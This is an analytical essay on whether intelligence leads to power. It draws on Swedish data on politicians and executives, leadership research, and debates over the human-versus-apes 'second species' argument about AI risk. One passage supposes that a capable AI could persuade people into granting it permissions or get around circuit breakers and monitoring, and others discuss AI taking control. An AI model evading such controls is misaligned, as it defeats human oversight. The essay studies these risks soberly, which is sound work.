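- **Permuted interiority.** This combines the last two ideas. The better position has to extend the range in every direction, but only after we have swapped the outcomes around.

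Real choices rarely fit the first two versions, because most actions open some options and close others. A dictator, for example, can start a war but may have lost the chance of a quiet private life.

Tarsney proves that no ranking can order every pair of positions and also predict which one an agent with unknown goals would be more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions, neither of which is simply more powerful. In the first position, you can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, you can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three with a sixth each. The first is better for someone who would be happy with anything except one disaster, because they can rule it out, while the second is better for someone who wants only one outcome, because it gives them a half chance of it instead of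 a third.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position would serve an agent better, whatever its goals. Real agents are unlikely to have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that coming close to it would be nearly as attractive.

Even absolute power in this sense need not involve domination. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken any power from the rest. Presumably any of them could also object, so nobody dominates anyone in Pettit's sense. But when people want different toppings and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting their choice only if the others are unable to stop them.

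Tarsney also quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's warning that if we define power as the ability to pursue your ends without losing anything, it follows immediately that power is useful, but the claim is no longer interesting. The risk argument has the same problem when intelligence is defined as success, because the claim that intelligence brings success is then true by definition. Tarsney replies that the formal results are elementary but still informative, since they also show that some agents would take risks to gain power.

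### The case for a broad definition

Yudkowsky still prefers a broad definition. He and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that building superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the book's online supplement, they concede that nerds don't run the world. But by "intelligence" they mean what separates humans from mice, rather than what separates nerds from jocks. It includes the ability to walk on the moon, to move a crowd to tears and to aim a rifle.

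They also count charisma as part of intelligence because the brain produces it, whether or not the charismatic person knows how.

This is a sensible choice if we want to know what a machine could do to us, since a machine that could do everything a human brain can do would not be limited to book-learning. The definition counts skill at aiming a rifle as part of intelligence, but not the rifle itself or an army. So Yudkowsky and Soares can agree that Stalin's power lay mostly outside his brain and still insist that his political talent was part of his intelligence.

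But coming from the brain can't be enough to make a trait part of intelligence, because ambition, cruelty and courage come from there too. If we counted those, intelligence would include the wish to dominate, and Pinker's distinction between being smart and wanting something would disappear. So we need to limit intelligence to what a brain can do, leaving out what it tends to do. Charisma still qualifies to the extent that it is a skill, though a person's face and voice may account for some of it.

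"The whole package" is also based on humans, and an AI's abilities may not come together as ours do. The same person can usually do mathematics and make a speech, although some people are much better at one than the other. An AI can be extraordinary at mathematics and poor at office work. The broad definition describes what a machine would need to match us, but progress on part of the package doesn't show that the rest will follow.

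Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their argument depends on a precise definition of intelligence. Their *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* points out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains must explain this difference, even if we can't say exactly what, just as a forest fire will burn you whether or not you understand combustion. They use "intelligence" to mean what a system can do, however it works inside. They argue that if a machine did research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, its effects would be enormous even if we decided it was "not truly intelligent".

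They are right about the label, but their comparison of humans and chimpanzees doesn't show how much of the difference comes from individual brains and how much from the tools and knowledge people have built up together.

### The case for studying power directly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, attribute the capacity to dominate mainly to tools and knowledge. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but were nothing like a rival species. They use the comparison to describe current AI, predict what it will be like in the foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

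*AI as Normal Technology* argues that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence. It therefore separates a system's capability from its power, and treats superintelligence as incoherent once the two are separated. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, quotes the claim more cautiously, as applying to superintelligence "as usually conceptualized".

The distinction suggests that people could limit what a system controls without limiting how well it thinks. Narayanan and Kapoor list several ways to do this, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege" (giving a system only the permissions its task requires). In the example, they would prevent X from getting an army without limiting X's intelligence.

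The charge of incoherence seems too strong. We can describe a system that plans, persuades and invents better than any person without saying what it controls, so superintelligence can be a coherent idea about capability. Such a system wouldn't automatically have power, but we can't assume it would remain without it. It might talk someone into giving it more permissions or find a way around the circuit breaker, so how well the controls work depends partly on how capable the system is.

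People who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on limiting AI's power. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) describe what two camps share. One is associated with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, and the other sees AI as a normal technology. Both support independent audits, transparency requirements for developers, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also support preventing AI from repeatedly improving itself without oversight, so the agreement covers how systems become more capable as well as what they control.

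Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will transform the economy and society slowly. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they distinguish between AI methods, the applications built on them and people's adoption of those applications, each with its own timescale. Their prediction could turn out to be wrong however we define intelligence.

### Which disagreements are only about words?

Muehlhauser recommends a test for this, based on the party game Taboo, in which players describe something without using certain words. He imagines Albert and Barry arguing about whether a tree that falls with nobody around makes a sound. Albert means vibrations in the air, and Barry means an experience in someone's mind. If they stop saying "sound" and say what they mean, they have nothing left to argue about.

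Whether Stalin was highly intelligent likewise depends partly on what the word means. Someone who says he was may mean that he outmanoeuvred his rivals, someone who says he wasn't may mean that he could never have been a physicist, and both may be right. The dispute over whether charisma is part of intelligence is also mostly verbal. Patel leaves it out and Yudkowsky and Soares include it, but they agree that a digital mind could be charismatic.

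Other disagreements remain even if we stop using the word "intelligence". If we say that AI is getting better at coding and mathematics, rather than becoming more intelligent, we still don't know whether the same progress will make it better at winning allies or running an organisation. Patel expects the connection to be weak. If it is strong, his objection to the risk argument is much weaker, even if he is right about how to use the word.

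We can also ask how much a better mind could achieve from a weak position. In our invented example, X achieved 10% of its goals without an army and Y achieved 5%. If a superhuman planner could achieve 60% from the same position, denying it an army would give much less protection than denying X one.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether people could limit such a system's resources at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary methods of control can do a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be able to build its own infrastructure, and if they are right, denying it ours would only slow it down.

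## Do more intelligent people gain more power?

Galton started with eminent men and inferred their ability from their eminence. A better study would measure people's ability while they are young and then track how much power they gain. The Swedish armed forces unintentionally collected the data for such a study. While military service was compulsory, almost every Swedish man went through two days of tests at about age 18.

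A written test of reasoning, verbal, spatial and technical ability gave each man a score from 1 to 9. Each point is half a standard deviation, or about 7.5 IQ points. A psychologist then interviewed men and gave them a second score from 1 to 9 for traits such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The two scores are not wholly independent, because the psychologist saw the test result first.

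Researchers have since linked these scores to records of who became a politician or a chief executive. Voters can remove politicians and boards can dismiss executives, so the studies concern power in general rather than domination.

### Politicians

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used records of more than 200,000 people who stood for municipal councils or parliament in Sweden between 1982 and 2010. The scores below are averages for men born between 1951 and 1980.

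| | Test score | Interview score |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Stood for a council but lost | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Won a council seat | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 6.8 |

On the written test, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84. These correspond to IQs of about 110 and 113.

Comparing the candidates with each other is more informative than comparing them with the public, because all of them had run for office. The winners outscored the losers, and the candidates at the top of their party's list outscored those further down. This is not quite a fair test, since some people near the bottom of a list probably didn't expect or want to win.

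Family background explains only part of the pattern. Elected politicians also outscored their own brothers, by 70% as much as they outscored the population.

Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that ability rises steadily with political power. But they also say that Swedes commonly see mayors as more influential than ordinary members of parliament, and mayors score lower. So the ranking by ability doesn't quite match the ranking by power.

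### Chief executives and their height

In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some time between 2004 and 2010. The armed forces had also recorded the men's height, so we can check Patel's guess that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract ability than with height.

The table gives the averages for chief executives in standard deviations above the average man.

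| | Test score | Interview score | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest firms (21,937 men) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Largest firms (148 men) | 1.04 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

The smallest firms had assets below 100 million kronor (about $13 million), and the largest had more than 10 billion kronor. The heads of the largest firms were 4.4 centimetres taller than average, but they stood out more for their test scores and most of all for their interview scores. When the researchers used all three traits to predict who became a chief executive, the interview score got 58% of the weight, the test score 31% and height 12%. An extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

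So Patel's guess seems to be wrong for chief executives. It could still be right for heads of state, who are far more powerful than the head of a Swedish company. But ability's lead over height is, if anything, larger in the largest firms than in the smallest, although 148 men are too few to establish a trend.

A reader replied to Patel by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Of the 148 men, only one scored below 5 on the written test, compared with 35% of all men, so low ability seems to be a serious obstacle to gaining power. High ability is far from enough, though. The median head of a large firm scored higher than 83% of men, but more than 200,000 men in the sample scored higher than he did.

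### Studies of leadership

Most research on this subject looks at leadership rather than power. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. The correlation rose to 0.27 after correction for range restriction, which weakens a correlation when a sample includes only a narrow range of people. For example, height predicts success less well among basketball professionals than it would among people in general, because nearly all the professionals are tall.

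Leadership correlated more strongly with perceived intelligence than with scores on written tests. This could be because seeming clever helps people become leaders, or because people assume that their leaders must be clever, which is the mistake Galton made.

Intelligence did not clearly matter more than personality. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) point out that an earlier analysis found effects of 0.16 to 0.24 for personality traits, similar to the 0.21 for intelligence. Neither analysis controlled for the traits studied in the other, so we can't tell how much intelligence and personality each contribute separately.

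Very high intelligence may make people seem worse at leading. EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?* describes a study by John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton of 379 mid-level managers in seven multinational companies. According to the British Psychological Society, the managers' leadership ratings fell at the upper end of the IQ range, and the decline was clear beyond an IQ of 128. The most intelligent managers used effective leadership styles less, but they did not use harmful ones more.

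These ratings came mainly from subordinates rather than from objective measures of performance. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge leaders mostly by results.

The way companies choose managers could also produce such a decline. Suppose a company promotes employees who are either brilliant or good with people. Its brilliant managers will then be worse with people, on average, than its other managers, even if the two qualities are unrelated in the population. The study is therefore weak evidence that a higher IQ would make any particular manager worse at leading.

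Adams and colleagues found no similar decline in the pay of chief executives. When they divided the top 4% of test scores into four groups, pay kept rising roughly in line with ability.

### Do the highest earners have the highest ability?

Income is an imperfect proxy for power, but it is easier to measure. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) analysed the test scores and earnings of 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose strongly with pay over most of the range but levelled off above about €60,000 a year, at roughly one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

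The researchers had expected this. They argue that social background and early advantages matter more than ability for reaching the very top. They also found a weaker levelling-off for prestige. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

A reply, *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, finds that in its data the relationship between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top instead of levelling off. This holds whether we look at how much people of a given ability earn or at how able people with given earnings are. The levelling-off is therefore not yet established.

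The figures for chief executives fit either view. Those who run larger firms earn more and score higher, which suggests that ability doesn't level off as pay rises. But the heads of the largest firms, most of whom earn more than 99.9% of the population, score only about one standard deviation above average, which is where Keuschnigg and colleagues found the plateau. One possible explanation is that many people just below the top are doctors and engineers, who score as high as these executives or higher. Average ability could then stay flat as pay rises, even if cleverer executives earn more than other executives.

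### American presidents

The evidence on American presidents is much weaker, because hardly any of them took an IQ test. Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, openness, intellectual brilliance, and leadership*, estimated scores for all 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush. Studies of this kind infer IQ from things that correlate with it, such as education, academic honours and occupation (Scientific American, *How Smart Should the President Be?*). Simonton's estimates ran from 118 for Ulysses S. Grant to 165 for John Quincy Adams, and presidents with higher scores tended to get higher ratings for greatness.

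Only eight of the presidents had published IQ assessments, and those were estimates from biographies. Simonton also had ratings of "intellectual brilliance" for 39 presidents and of openness to experience for 32. He estimated the missing values statistically from the relationships among the known ones. The results can be very imprecise. History News Network gives a range of 107.8 to 139.9 for Warren Harding, from slightly above average to the top 1%.

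The scores may also depend on the success they are meant to explain. Biographers know how a presidency turned out, and may describe a successful president as brilliant partly for that reason. Historians who have read the same biographies then rate his greatness. Education is also a poor guide to intelligence, because in earlier centuries it depended heavily on family wealth.

Even perfectly accurate scores would not show whether intelligence helps people become president, because the study includes only presidents. At most, they could show whether the more intelligent presidents did the job better.

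### Why the most powerful person is rarely the most intelligent

Suppose the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.3, slightly above the corrected figure for leadership. Someone with more power than all but one person in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above average on the scale of power. We can estimate their IQ by multiplying this by the correlation and converting the result to IQ points:

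100 + 15 × 0.3 × 4.75 ≈ 121

About 8% of people have an IQ at least this high. In a city of a million people, we would therefore expect roughly 80,000 to be at least as intelligent as the city's most powerful person.

An IQ of 121 is only the average for people at this level of power, and their IQs would vary almost as much as everyone else's. About one in six would have an IQ below 107. Roughly 1 in 4,100 would also be at the one-in-a-million level of intelligence, an IQ of about 171. That is about 240 times the chance for a random person, so intelligence makes a real difference, but the most powerful person is still almost never the most intelligent.

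This happens because reaching the very top takes many advantages at once. Someone with an IQ of 171 could easily lack ambition, charm or luck. There are so many more people with an IQ of 120 that some of them will have all the other advantages.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- We can rank everyone's power on a single scale. Real power is probably much more unequal than a bell curve, but we can still give people bell-curve scores according to their rank.
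- IQ follows the bell curve too, and average IQ rises with power at the same rate all the way up. The dispute over top earners is a reason to doubt this.
- The correlation really is 0.3. Nobody has measured it for power in general. A correlation of 0.2 would give an expected IQ of 114, and 0.5 would give 136.

The Swedish executives provide a rough check. The 148 heads of the largest firms were about one in 8,600 of the men in the sample. If they were also the 148 most powerful men in it, a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and power would put their average test score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The actual figure was 1.04, which implies a correlation of about 0.27. The same method gives 0.33 for the interview score and 0.17 for height. The assumption about their power isn't exactly right, since some of these men must have had less power than a cabinet minister.

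### A modest correlation is not the same as a small effect

A correlation of 0.3 may sound as if intelligence does little, but a correlation also depends on how much everything else varies. Suppose we score power in points. Each standard deviation of intelligence adds 3 points, and all other influences together have a standard deviation of 9.5 points. The correlation between intelligence and power is then

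3 ÷ √(3² + 9.5²) = 0.30

If the other influences varied half as much, the correlation would be 0.53, but a given gain in intelligence would still add the same amount of power.

A modest correlation can also make a large difference to someone's chance of reaching the top. With a correlation of 0.3, a person with an IQ of 130 is about 21 times as likely as a person with an IQ of 100 to reach the one-in-a-million level of power, though their chance is still only about 7 in a million.

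These figures don't show that intelligence causes people to gain power. A rich family might give a child both a better education and better connections, which would make intelligence look more important than it is. Comparing Swedish politicians with their brothers deals with much of this problem, but brothers can still differ in health, schooling or ambition.

Ambition could hide part of the effect of intelligence. If many clever people would rather be doctors than politicians, intelligence will correlate only weakly with power even if it greatly helps those who seek it. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the cleverest people may not consider a chief executive's job worth the pressure. But in their study they doubt that this is the main explanation. About 54,000 men with known occupations had a better combination of the three traits than the median head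 of a large firm. A third of them, some 18,000, had gone into corporate management, and 3,610 of those were already running smaller companies.

However, there were only 148 top jobs, so nearly all of the 18,000 would have missed out no matter how much they wanted one. Many able men had suitable careers, but the numbers don't measure how hard each of them tried to reach the top.

Inheritance also weakens the correlation, because an heir doesn't have to compete for the position. In Adams and colleagues' data, heirs who ran family firms had an average test score of 5.7, compared with 6.3 for the heads of firms that no family controlled. But founders who ran their own family firms averaged only 5.8, so a low score doesn't always mean that someone inherited the job. Swedish politics seems fairly open, since the fathers of mayors had average incomes and the fathers of members of parliament were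 only moderately better off. In a hereditary monarchy, the correlation between a person's intelligence and their chance of becoming king could be close to zero, even if intelligence greatly helped everyone else at court.

Keuschnigg and colleagues think luck probably plays a major role among top earners (University of Amsterdam, 2023). An early internship or a useful acquaintance may lead to a promotion, which makes the next promotion easier. A small early advantage in ability could grow in the same way, so we can't tell from someone's long climb to the top whether luck or ability started it.

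None of these studies includes a dictator. The Swedish ones cover only men in a stable democracy with strong parties and courts, and the mix of abilities that helps someone gain power there may differ from the mix that helped Stalin.

### Does strategy reward intelligence less than technical work?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use the Swedish scores in an argument about AI. They distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, from long-term strategy, which nobody can judge with confidence until someone has tried it. They accept that AI may far surpass people at the first kind of work. But they argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in strategy, because the world contains many people who are hard to predict, and small events can have large consequences.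 Beyond a certain point in the future, they argue, even the best forecaster does no better than someone using a rule of thumb.

Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They also think that people helped by AI engineers and advisers could hold their own against an AI pursuing its own plans.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Dal Bó and colleagues' average test scores for different occupations in 2011. Doctors scored 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Members of parliament scored 6.4 and mayors 6.2, while chief executives ranged from 5.8 in small firms to 6.7 in large ones. The leaders generally scored lower than the professionals but earned more. Barak and Edelman would expect the cleverest people to be in charge if long-term strategy rewarded intelligence as much as technical work does.

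The scores may reflect how people get these jobs more than what the jobs reward. Swedish universities admit students by their school grades, so medical schools select directly for something close to what the written test measures. Voters and boards look for other qualities as well, and a job that requires several qualities will usually attract people who are less exceptional in each. Economists, for example, had higher test scores than mayors but lower interview scores. As a reader replied to Patel, intelligence can still be "a strong input" even though other traits matter too.

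Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm. If intelligence above a fairly low level didn't help with strategy, large firms would have little reason to choose cleverer leaders than small firms do. But their boards might choose them anyway because they like impressive qualifications.

Company performance could give Barak and Edelman better support. Adams and colleagues followed about 1,700 chief executives who moved between firms, to separate each leader's effect from the firm's. Cleverer leaders borrowed more and bought more companies, but their firms made slightly lower returns on their assets. The three traits together explained very little of the differences between leaders. These results fit the idea that extra intelligence adds little to strategy at the top. But struggling firms may also seek out cleverer leaders, which would make those leaders' effect on returns look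 worse than it is.

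## Does intelligence explain the power of humans over animals and of some societies over others?

The heads of Sweden's largest firms outscore the average Swedish man by about 16 IQ points. People who expect a superintelligence to be powerful usually have in mind the much larger difference between humans and other animals. Gorillas are far stronger than we are, yet their survival depends on our decisions.

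### The species argument

Yudkowsky gave a version of this argument in 2007 in *The Power of Intelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Five million years ago, predators had teeth and claws, and their prey had shells, horns and venom. No species won outright, because another would evolve to crack the shell or tolerate the venom. Then an animal appeared that had no armour, claws or venom, and its descendants built nuclear weapons and walked on the moon.

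Yudkowsky uses the story to answer people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money. Early humans had neither, and no other species offered to sell them any. They invented both. (He means intelligence in his broad sense, as whatever separates humans from mice.)

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same worry the gorilla problem. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes a passage in which he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." He asks whether people could keep their supremacy among much more intelligent machines. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) attributes similar reasoning to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control. Russell says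 that if our power over the world comes from our intelligence, more intelligent machines will have more power than we do.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets the argument out in steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" appears with abilities superior to ours, we will lose control of the future.
3. AI will be such a species.

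One objection is that intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance among animals. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but they don't rule moths. This counts against the idea that each increase in intelligence brings more power, but not against the idea that intelligence brings great power once it passes some threshold, which only humans have passed.

But the threshold version also weakens the argument about AI. Humans are already past the threshold, so the comparison with gorillas can't show how much a mind would gain by going further. There might be a second threshold above us, but we can't learn whether there is from the history of any animal.

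A second objection is that "cognitive abilities" could mean almost anything. A calculator does arithmetic better than any person, but this gives it no power over people, so we need to know which abilities matter.

Dominance also doesn't have to end in extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* questions the assumption that more intelligent species "naturally" drive less intelligent ones extinct. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* adds that powerful countries today don't wipe out weaker ones, and that most colonies eventually became independent. This is limited comfort, because we would be badly off in the gorillas' situation even if we survived.

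### Power from accumulated culture

The most serious objection is to the first step. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order furniture, electronics and drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other systems that let huge numbers of strangers work together.

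Anthropologists call this build-up of knowledge over generations cumulative culture. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that a population with fairly weak individual intelligence can produce far more sophisticated things than any single genius if its members keep inventing and selecting ideas for long enough. Even simple objects such as paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse designs first.

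Sometimes culture works better when people don't think for themselves. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People have to leach and toast it thoroughly, because less thorough preparation can remove the bitter taste but leave enough cyanide to cause serious illness over many years. A clever cook who tried a quicker method would see no immediate harm and might conclude that the extra work was pointless.

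### Comparing children with apes

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, young children should outperform apes on every kind of task. If our main advantage is learning from each other, children should do much better than apes on social tasks before they outperform them on physical ones. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

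| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Adding quantities | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching someone | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

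The children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, but the children were about twice as successful on social ones. By far the largest difference was in learning by watching. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use them to acquire most of the other abilities that adult humans have and apes lack.

But the children did better than the apes on three of the four causality tasks, and worse only on the one that involved using a tool. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability could therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to what we normally call intelligence.

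The difference in age is another problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and had already caught up with them. The children's later progress could come from culture, as Herrmann and colleagues argue, or from continued brain development, and a single test at two and a half can't distinguish between these explanations.

Upbringing may also explain part of the social gap. University of Portsmouth's *Environment, more than evolution, might underlie human-ape differences in social cognition* reports the criticism that many such studies compare apes with children when only the children have grown up with pointing and other human customs. We can't tell from such a comparison whether species or experience caused the difference. The apes in this experiment had grown up in close contact with human carers, which reduces the problem, but a sanctuary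 is still very different from a family home. On the pointing task, the apes did as well as the children.

The tests also may not detect some important differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, 2012). The experiment with young children is good evidence that they are unusually good at learning from people, but much weaker evidence that humans have no general advantage in reasoning.

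### Stranded explorers and lost tools

Henrich also examines intelligent adults who lose access to the right culture. OpenEvo's *Lost explorers* summarises his cases of nineteenth-century European and American explorers who died in Australia or the Arctic, in places where hunter-gatherers had lived for thousands of years.

One case is the expedition that Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills led across Australia in 1860–61. On the way back, they ran out of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people made flour from nardoo, a fern that can cause vitamin B1 deficiency if it isn't prepared properly. The explorers ate large amounts of nardoo but apparently missed part of the preparation, and both leaders grew weak and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

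This case shows how little general intelligence may help someone who needs local knowledge quickly. But the explorers had only weeks or months to learn, whereas the Yandruwandha's ancestors had thousands of years. Henrich also picked cases that ended badly, and bad leadership contributed to this one. The explorers might have survived if they had been clever enough to ask for more help.

Henrich's other evidence concerns tools that whole societies lost. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia after the last ice age, and he argues that its population was then too small to maintain some of its skills. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or insight. The change in skill from one generation to the next is

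−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. A larger population makes it more likely that someone will match or improve on the best. If α is 7 and β is 1, a society needs about 616 learners to keep the skill from declining. For a harder skill with an α of 9, it needs about 4,550. So a society can lose a technology without anyone in it becoming less intelligent.

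Henrich's result depends heavily on his assumptions. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports an objection by Bentley and O'Brien that he uses a distribution other than the bell curve and assumes that people strongly prefer to copy the most skilled. Under a bell curve, exceptionally good copies are rarer, so a larger population helps less. If people copy at random, a larger population may not help at all.

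The history of Tasmania is also disputed. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeological record which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. The paper also describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Over successive generations of participants, the planes flew further only when people saw one predecessor's work, possibly because people struggled to keep track of more than one design.

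Other experiments support the idea that groups matter. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and computer-controlled learners make virtual tools. Groups made more complex tools than any isolated individual could in the same time, and did best when they were large, only partly connected, and could easily learn from others. So population size probably matters in some conditions, but Tasmania is a doubtful example.

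### What would separate the two explanations?

Intelligence and culture are compatible explanations, because people need certain mental abilities to accumulate culture. They have to copy accurately, understand what a teacher means and recognise a better design. Derex and Boyd found that individual reasoning also played an important part in innovation.

Culture may also have made individuals more intelligent. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Although all the animals lived in zoos, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that animals with more opportunities to learn from each other evolve greater intelligence, though the two species could differ for many other reasons.

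*The origins of human cumulative culture* applies similar reasoning to humans, arguing that our advanced mental abilities evolved because our ancestors depended more and more on passing on culture. On that account, it is hard to say whether intelligence or culture came first, because each depended on the other.

Human brains have been about their present size for at least 100,000 years, yet people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and gained most of their power over nature much more recently. A change in individual brains can't easily explain such rapid growth in power, but accumulating knowledge and larger societies can.

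Attempts to raise apes among people suggest that access to human culture is not enough to give an animal human abilities. Some of these apes learned to use large numbers of signs or symbols, but none came close to learning what an ordinary child learns. So a difference in minds helps explain why humans rather than chimpanzees built civilisations, while culture explains most of what happened afterwards.

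To learn which mental abilities matter most, we could also compare simulated societies whose members reason well but copy each other poorly with societies whose members do the reverse. If the good copiers consistently gained more control over their surroundings, "more intelligent species win" would be a misleading summary of human history.

### Are some groups more intelligent than others?

If so much human power comes from working together, we might expect some groups to be better at it than others. In 2010, Anita Woolley and her colleagues tested whether groups have a general ability like g. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in their scores,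 much as g does for individuals.

This "collective intelligence" correlated at only about 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and at 0.26 with their skill at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups did worse when a few people did most of the talking.

Other researchers got very different results. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups in three studies with 312 people in total. They found no benefit from taking turns to speak. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed published data and questioned whether there was a meaningful general factor. They showed that low effort by a few groups could make one appear.

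Two analyses from 2021 pooled more evidence. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a general factor of collective intelligence. They concluded that how a group works together predicts this factor better than its members' individual skill does. Luke Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between collective intelligence and performance on separate tasks, while members' average IQ had almost no correlation with performance. But only four of their studies had measured individual IQ, and about 80% were too small to detect the relevant effects reliably. Rowe and colleagues advised against accepting the idea of collective intelligence until researchers had shown that it adds something beyond individual IQ.

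Random assignment makes the effect of individual ability harder to detect, because average IQ varies only half as much among random groups of four as it does among individuals. Cooperation probably matters a lot, but its importance relative to individual ability is uncertain. We also learn little about a political party or an army from watching a few strangers solve puzzles for an afternoon, because parties and armies depend on rules and loyalties that take years to build.

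### Do test scores matter more for nations?

Patel extends the argument to whole countries, using Garett Jones's finding that IQ correlates more strongly with the success of nations than with individual incomes. The proposed explanation is that smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects as complicated as making semiconductors.

But we should expect a stronger correlation between averages even if clever people do nothing for their neighbours. Suppose each IQ point raises a person's own income by 1%, and luck varies with a standard deviation of 48%. The correlation between IQ and income is then

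15 ÷ √(15² + 48²) ≈ 0.30

Now take towns of 10,000 people whose average IQs have a standard deviation of 3. Individual luck almost cancels out within each town, leaving a standard deviation of only 0.48%. The correlation between average IQ and average income is

3 ÷ √(3² + 0.48²) ≈ 0.99

The correlation more than triples, although income rises by the same amount with each point of IQ as before. To show that intelligence benefits other people, we have to compare the increases in income per point, not the correlations.

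In 2010, Jones and Joel Schneider estimated that one IQ point predicts about 1% higher wages for an individual. This relationship would explain only about a sixth of the income inequality between countries. Incomes rise much more steeply with average IQ scores across countries than wages do with individual scores, and Jones attributes much of the difference to the benefits that people bring each other.

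He has some separate evidence that cleverer groups cooperate more. In 2008, he compared experiments in which students at American universities played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average SAT score. This fits his explanation, but selective universities differ from others in more than test scores.

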